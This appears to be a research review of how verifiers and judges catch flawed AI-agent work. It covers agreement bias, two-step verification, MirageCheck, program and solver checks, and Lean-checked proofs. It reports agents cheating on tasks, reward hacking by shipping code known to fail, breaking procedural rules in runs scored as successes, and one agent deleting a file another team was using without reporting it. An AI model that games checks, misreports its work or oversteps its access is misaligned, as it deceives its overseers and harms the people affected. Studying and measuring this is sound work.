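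A trick that works on one kind of task earns reward only there. If a hundred kinds of task share the same amount of training, each trick gets about a hundredth of the reinforcement, while working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced on all of them. But trying to do what the user wants also works across tasks, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over good intentions. Reward-seeking has the advantage where the grader rewards something the user didn't want, for instance when a judge approves incorrect work.

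### From the training grader to a deployed verifier

The grader used in training is usually not the verifier in the deployed pipeline, so an executor that learned to satisfy the grader may not be able to fool the verifier. Højmark and colleagues measured how models respond to beliefs about a grader, and Rosu and Wang found that their auditor's skills transferred to new targets. Neither result gives a false acceptance rate for a separate verifier.

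Researchers could test for transfer by training an executor on one judge's scores, then giving a second judge the executor's wrong results from before and after training. The second judge's false acceptance rate should rise if the executor learned something that persuades judges in general, but stay about the same if it only exploited a quirk of the first judge. The experiment would also need a comparison executor trained on true outcomes to the same accuracy, because errors may become harder to detect as any executor improves. Without such evidence, it is unclear whether training on judges' scores contributes to the overselling seen in real coding sessions.

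Released models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, tests 20 models on ordinary tasks and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal also describes an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

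Small differences near the bottom of the range mean little, since a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%. The full range is too wide to dismiss this way, and rates can differ widely between models from the same developer, as they do among the three Google models.

If a verifier missed half of cheats, about 4 would get through in 1,000 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 314 in 1,000 runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even a verifier that caught 95% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheats would let through about 31. Choosing a different executor could therefore prevent more approved cheating than greatly improving the verifier. This calculation assumes the verifier misses the same share of each model's cheats, which Gray Swan's rates don't measure.

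## Tests of verifiers that gather their own evidence

A designer can try to improve a judge by changing how it reasons about the material it already has or by giving it new evidence. Either change may lower the false acceptance rate, but so would rejecting more work indiscriminately. A fair evaluation therefore reports both how many wrong results and how many correct results the judge rejects.

### Writing down expectations first

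In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested judges from more than 13 model families on recorded runs of agents that used websites, desktop software and a robot. The judges tended to approve flawed runs and to produce reasoning that justified the approval, which the paper calls agreement bias. In the worst cases they detected only half of the failures. The bias persisted across more than 28 ways of asking for a verdict, and majority voting didn't remove it. It also appeared when agent and judge ran on different models, so the own-error effect can't fully explain it.

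Their repair, Self-Grounded Verification (SGV), splits the judgment into two steps. The judge first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and writes down what a good run would involve. If the task is to add the cheapest opaque phone case to a shopping cart, the notes might include sorting by price and checking that the case is opaque. The judge then reads the whole run with these notes in view. The notes come from the model's general knowledge, so SGV adds no outside evidence, but the model writes them before the agent's account can influence it.

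SGV raised the share of failures detected by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14 points. Successes and failures were roughly balanced among the web runs, so rejecting more runs at random would have done little to raise accuracy. The higher accuracy is therefore some evidence that judges got better at telling good runs from bad. However, both figures are best results and may come from different models or settings. SGV is also limited at the refund desk, because a judge that misunderstands the restocking clause would write that misunderstanding into its notes.

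### Stricter judges and better judges

If a judge that approves 90% of correct work and 60% of wrong work starts rejecting a random third of what it used to approve, the two rates fall to 60% and 40%. Fewer mistakes get through, but the ratio of the rates, t/f, is still 1.5, so an approved result is no more likely to be correct than before. If a repair instead brought the rates to 80% and 40%, t/f would rise to 2, and with an executor that is right 70% of the time, precision would rise from 78% to 82%.

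When a judge becomes less tolerant of doubt, it usually rejects the most suspicious work first, and that alone can raise precision. To separate strictness from discrimination, researchers can set the old and new versions of a judge to reject the same share of correct work and compare how much wrong work each approves.

Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, found that changing how many planned actions a judge reviewed at once, before the agent carried any of them out, made judges stricter while appearing to improve them. In one test, they took correct plans for a shop's customer-service agent and replaced the last action shown with a wrong one that the shop's software would still accept, such as cancelling another customer's order. The judges reviewed these plans and matching ones without the error. The table gives the results for two of the six judges.

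| Actions reviewed at once | Errors caught, Claude Opus 4.8 | Correct plans rejected, Claude Opus 4.8 | Errors caught, GPT-5.6 Sol | Correct plans rejected, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5% | 3.2% | 95.5% | 9.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 19.4% | 100% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 100% | 32.3% | 99.0% | 54.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 74.2% | 99.5% | 90.3% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With eight actions, both judges rejected every plan, so their verdicts carried no information, even though the longer reviews would look better if only the errors caught were counted. All six judges were best at telling correct plans from flawed ones when they reviewed one or two actions. The published percentages for correct plans imply a sample of only about 31, but a rise from 3% to 100% is far too large to be due to chance.

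Missing evidence caused much of the judges' difficulty in telling correct plans from flawed ones. A judge that reviews eight actions in advance doesn't know what the first seven would return. With eight actions, Llama-3.3-70B caught 97.0% of errors but also rejected 93.5% of correct plans, a difference of 3.5 points. When Han and colleagues supplied the missing results, the difference rose to 49 points. Warning judges about an agent's narration gave them no new evidence and mostly made them stricter.

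### Turning a disagreement into a measurement

Jin and colleagues, who ran the medical audit, looked for a way to get more evidence from an image the judge already had. One method was to have the model solve the question again without seeing the answer under review. In 79.0% of cases where the original answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. (The 76% given earlier comes from a separate analysis of 1,503 errors.) When used as a verifier, this method approved about 90% of wrong answers, more than the plain judge did.

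Showing the judge the answer also has a drawback, because the judge tends to agree with whatever answer it sees. Jin and colleagues took 68 yes-or-no questions on which Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, had approved one answer, and then proposed the opposite answer. On 63 of them, Phi-4 approved that answer too.

The paper's fix, MirageCheck, controls what the model sees at each stage and applies only to answers the judge has already approved. Suppose the judge has approved pneumonia as the answer to a question about a chest X-ray. A fresh copy of the model answers the question without seeing that answer and suggests a collapsed lung. In the Contrast stage, the model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that separates them, such as whether lung markings reach the chest wall. In the Measure stage, another fresh copy sees the image and the new question but neither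 answer, and records what it observes. In the Bind stage, the model reads the observation and the two answers in random order, without being told which one is under review, and picks the better-supported one. The approval stands only if the model picks the original answer.

The rival answer only determines what to look for and doesn't count as a vote, so it can be useful even if it is wrong.

The table gives averages over six models and five datasets. The approval rates for correct answers are calculated from the published balanced accuracy.

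| Method | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | t/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 71% | 81% | 1.15 |
| Re-solving and comparing | 90% | 94% | 1.05 |
| SGV | 59% | 74% | 1.25 |
| MirageCheck | 45% | 64% | 1.44 |

MirageCheck's false acceptance rate was 14.6 points lower than SGV's, but it also approved correct answers about 9.5 points less often. Compared with the plain judge, its approval rate was 26 points lower for wrong answers and 17 points lower for correct ones. (Averaging by dataset instead of by model puts false acceptance 19.4 points below SGV's, and gives the 84% approval of correct answers reported earlier for the plain judge.) If the executor is right 41.2% of the time, as these models were at the start of their correction loops, precision (the share of approved answers that are correct) would be about 45% with the plain judge, 47% with SGV and 50% with MirageCheck.

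Jin and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that MirageCheck was merely stricter by withdrawing the plain judge's approvals at random on one dataset. This left t/f at about 1.2, the same as for the plain judge, while MirageCheck raised it to 1.7. Random withdrawal can change t/f only by chance, so this was an easy test to pass. They also intended to withdraw as many approvals as MirageCheck did, but the published rates imply that the random control withdrew only about 9%, while MirageCheck withdrew about 44% of the wrong approvals and 19% of the correct ones. The plain judge had stated its confidence in each verdict, so a harder comparison would withdraw its least confident approvals first.

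MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer. A majority vote of nine plain judges approved 76% of wrong answers, compared with 56% for MirageCheck, but it rejected only 11% of correct answers, compared with MirageCheck's 25%. These figures cover the 1,103 of 2,400 cases in which every method in the comparison returned a verdict.

A smaller experiment tested whether any extra fact would help, or only one that settles the question. Five small models judged statements about whether a marked region lay left or right of an image's centre, or above or below it. They gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts with no extra fact, 44% with a true but irrelevant coordinate, and 57% with the coordinate that answered the question. Relevant evidence therefore helped, but the models often failed to use it. Even when they had the relevant coordinate and gave a usable verdict, they were correct only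 60% of the time.

Among cases where the initial answer was wrong, MirageCheck reduced the share in which the judge approved a wrong answer at some point in the five-round correction loop from 87.7% to 42.7%. For MedGemma, however, this share rose on three of the five datasets.

### Programs that inspect the result

MirageCheck relies on one model's reading of one picture. When the executor's work leaves a file or a database entry, a verifier can inspect it directly. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides checks of this kind for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. For each application, an AI agent wrote a Python program that reads the application's state from sources such as saved files, a profile database or a browser's debugging interface.

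People then labelled 120 completed runs. The programs' verdicts matched these labels on 113 runs (94%), while those of a judge using the same checklist matched on 95 (79%). The judge could pick out relevant steps from the record, look at their screenshots and ask for more, but some mistakes were almost invisible. In one example, an agent types two items into a single spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells. Wei and colleagues report overall agreement, which doesn't show how many of the judge's 25 disagreements were false approvals and how many were false rejections.

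The benchmark favours the programs because it includes only tasks whose outcomes a program can check. The researchers set aside 17 tasks that didn't qualify. In a drawing application, for example, a program may find an arrow in the file but be unable to tell whether it visibly connects the intended boxes.

The programs also needed a lot of debugging. In 159 of 450 trial runs, a program and a language-model evaluator disagreed at least once, and the program was at fault in 76 of those. An automated procedure repaired 68 of these. Before the repairs, the programs' agreement with people on the human-labelled runs was 85.2%, only about six points higher than the judge's. Afterwards it was 94.1%. Comparing the programs with the judge exposed these faults because the two made different mistakes. If both misread a task in the same way, they agree, and the procedure finds nothing to repair.

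### Leaving the logic to a solver

A verifier that knows the final state must still decide whether it satisfies the instruction, which can be hard when the instruction is complicated. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) leaves that step to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions holds. A language model turns the instruction into conditions, and the system collects the facts from the record, using the model where simple parsing isn't enough. In the paper's example, a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, and if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. The solver finds that the cost is within budget but the date is wrong, and it rejects the trip.

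Using Claude Opus 4.5, the system agreed with the reference verdicts 16.6 percentage points more often on average than the same model judging directly. (The detailed results average 17.7 points.) A version of the judge that could write and run Python checks gained about 6 points. These are accuracy figures, so they don't measure how much correct work the system rejected.

Zhou and colleagues argue that a formal proof is stronger than a Python check because it covers every possible input. That advantage hardly matters when the verifier checks one finished run with fixed facts. For example, both methods can confirm that $750 is within an $800 budget. The extra gain more likely came from dividing the judgment into small factual questions, which the Python version may not have done.

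Another weakness is that the reference verdicts came from a majority vote among three models, one of them Claude Opus 4.5 itself, and no person labelled the runs. Any error those models share would count as the right answer. Zhou and colleagues trace the system's own remaining errors mainly to the language model's two tasks, turning the instruction into conditions and extracting the facts.

### An agent that runs its own tests

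*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the verifier more freedom to decide what to test. It divides verification among six roles, all played by language models. One role lists the claims in the executor's account. Another writes the conditions that the finished work must meet, using only the task statement and basic information about the starting files. This second role never sees the executor's account, so the executor can't narrow the goal. A critic then looks for ways that incorrect work could meet every condition or correct work could fail one.

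The remaining roles choose a test for each condition, run it and review the evidence. An ordinary program combines the results. It never counts a crashed or unavailable test as a pass, and it withholds full approval if the only support comes from the executor's recorded actions rather than the delivered files.

In the main experiment, the verifier had to choose the best of five recorded runs for each of 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. The choice affected the result on only 36 tasks, where some runs had passed the benchmark's tests and others had failed. The verifier chose a passing run on 30 of these, compared with 24 for a judge that used the same model but only read the runs. The judge's developers had reported a result equivalent to about 28 with a different model and scoring method.

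The scoring may exaggerate the difference, because a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied runs had passed. A scale of five verdicts probably produces more ties than the judge's numerical scores do. Choosing among five runs is also a different task from accepting or rejecting one, so the experiment doesn't give a false acceptance rate. In two of the six failures, the verifier approved a wrong run, and in two others it rejected the only correct one. In the last two, it couldn't run the tests needed to decide.

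Verifying one run took tens of minutes, while the paper reports that generating one took about three minutes. The judge took only seconds per comparison.

Sun and colleagues also connected the verifier to a working agent, using the same model for the agent and every verifier role. The agent completed 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks with the verifier and 63 without it. With the verifier, it solved 16 tasks that it had failed alone and failed 6 that it had solved alone. On 12 hard mathematics problems, it solved 11 with the verifier and 8 without. On one of these problems, the agent gave the same wrong value in both runs, off by about 10⁻¹⁵. The error was too small to detect by comparing numbers, but the verifier refuted the value with a mathematical argument and the agent corrected it.

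This suggests that a model can catch its own errors if the check uses a different method from the solution. But the verifier made runs about ten times as long, and the agent working alone didn't get the same amount of computing for further attempts.

Simple program checks take far less compute. In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) ran such checks first and asked a judge only about work that passed them. One check tested whether the answer appeared anywhere in the material the agent had retrieved. In a pilot of 47 runs, program checks made eight of the nine corrections without any extra model calls. They can't replace the judge entirely, because a program passes any error its condition doesn't cover.

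### Correct results and broken procedures

A check on the final state does not show how the executor reached it, so the refund that skipped the eligibility step would pass. *GAUGE* and Advani's count of false successes both relied on benchmark outcomes, so both would record such a run as a success.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined runs that a benchmark had scored as successes and measured how often the agent had broken at least one requirement. The share was about 27% for GPT-5 and reached 78% for a Mistral model on airline tasks. The requirements cover procedure, following the user's intent, and answering the user's questions. Counting only successes without a violation changed the ranking of models. Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 0.27 on this measure and overtook the Mistral model, which scored 0.16.

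*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with perfect outcome scores. The violations vary in importance. In 128 of 140 Claude runs, the agent broke a rule by messaging the user and calling a tool in the same turn, which a customer would hardly care about, whereas an unauthorised refund would matter to the company. These figures measure how often agents break the written rules, so a designer still has to decide which rules justify rejecting a result.

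A short program can sometimes check a procedure in place of a judge. For example, it can confirm that the eligibility call came before the refund if it reads the trajectory as well as the shop's accounts and someone has written a rule requiring that order.

### Who writes the check

Outcome checks can also be incomplete. One Terminal-Bench task asks for code that finds a small matrix's largest eigenvalue and the matching eigenvector faster than a standard library does. The task statement gives an equation that the two must satisfy. One agent used a shortcut for two-by-two matrices that fails when some entries are enormous and others small. Sun and colleagues' verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the code's answer did not satisfy the equation.

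The benchmark had given this code full marks, but its correctness tests used only one random matrix of each size, and its speed test did not check the answers. Sun and colleagues call the solution reward hacking. It could be an ordinary numerical bug, but the agent had seen a similar failure in its own testing and delivered the code anyway. The experiment on choosing runs used the benchmark's scores as ground truth, so a verifier could lose credit there for correctly rejecting this code.

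The same verifier sometimes checked the executor's results against the executor's own work. In a task to find the fifth most similar document to a query, it compared the answer with the ranking that the executor had computed. That ranking was wrong, but the verifier approved the answer because it matched. A stronger model in the verifier's roles avoided this mistake. But both models approved a database repair after testing it against the executor's repaired database. Both also read a task too literally, rejecting a correct video-processing program because it imported a standard Python module that the task hadn't listed.

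Using a program as the verifier doesn't remove the risk of a shared misreading, because somebody has to write the program. If whoever writes a program that checks refunds misreads the restocking clause in the same way as the executor, the program will calculate the same wrong amount and approve it every time.

Sun and colleagues hide the executor's account from whoever writes the checks, but this doesn't remove the risk. Researchers could measure the risk by having different models and people write checks for the same set of wrong results from the executor, then counting how many each writer's checks approve. Sun and colleagues came closest to this when they replaced the verifier's model, but they did so only on selected tasks where they had already found errors.

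### What remains when a proof checker decides

In computer-checked mathematics, writing the check takes little more than a single line. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude agents proved in 11 days that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof is about 13 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, and it assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. The agents could not have got a faulty step accepted by describing it confidently, because the program tests only whether each step follows logically.

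However, a proof checker such as Lean rejects sound arguments until someone spells out every detail. Lean could not accept Andrew Wiles's original 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995, as written. Translating the argument took about six billion tokens of model output, so in this case the executor put in most of the effort that reliable checking required.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote for the proof was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote all the intermediate statements and usually reviewed whether each was true before working on it. These reviews caught several false statements and saved effort, but the final theorem doesn't depend on them, because the proof checker would not have accepted a proof of a false statement, and a true but irrelevant statement would not have led to the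 goal.

The checker cannot detect an error in the goal itself, because it would also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. If the stated theorem had covered only exponents divisible by four, a case that Fermat's own methods settle, a far easier proof would have passed. A separate program therefore confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the Lean community's main library.

The checker is a program and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 that made a bogus proof of the same theorem appear valid. The developers have since released a patch. Anthropic's proof also passed two external checkers. As in N-version programming, this protects against a fault in one checker unless the others share it.

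Fermat's theorem is unusually easy to state, and a trusted formal version already existed. Other projects need more human review. In a Lean community (2025) discussion of an earlier AI-assisted formalisation, a team member said that people had manually checked the critical statements. The refund desk's restocking clause has no library version, so a person would have to read the clause and confirm that the formal rule matches it.
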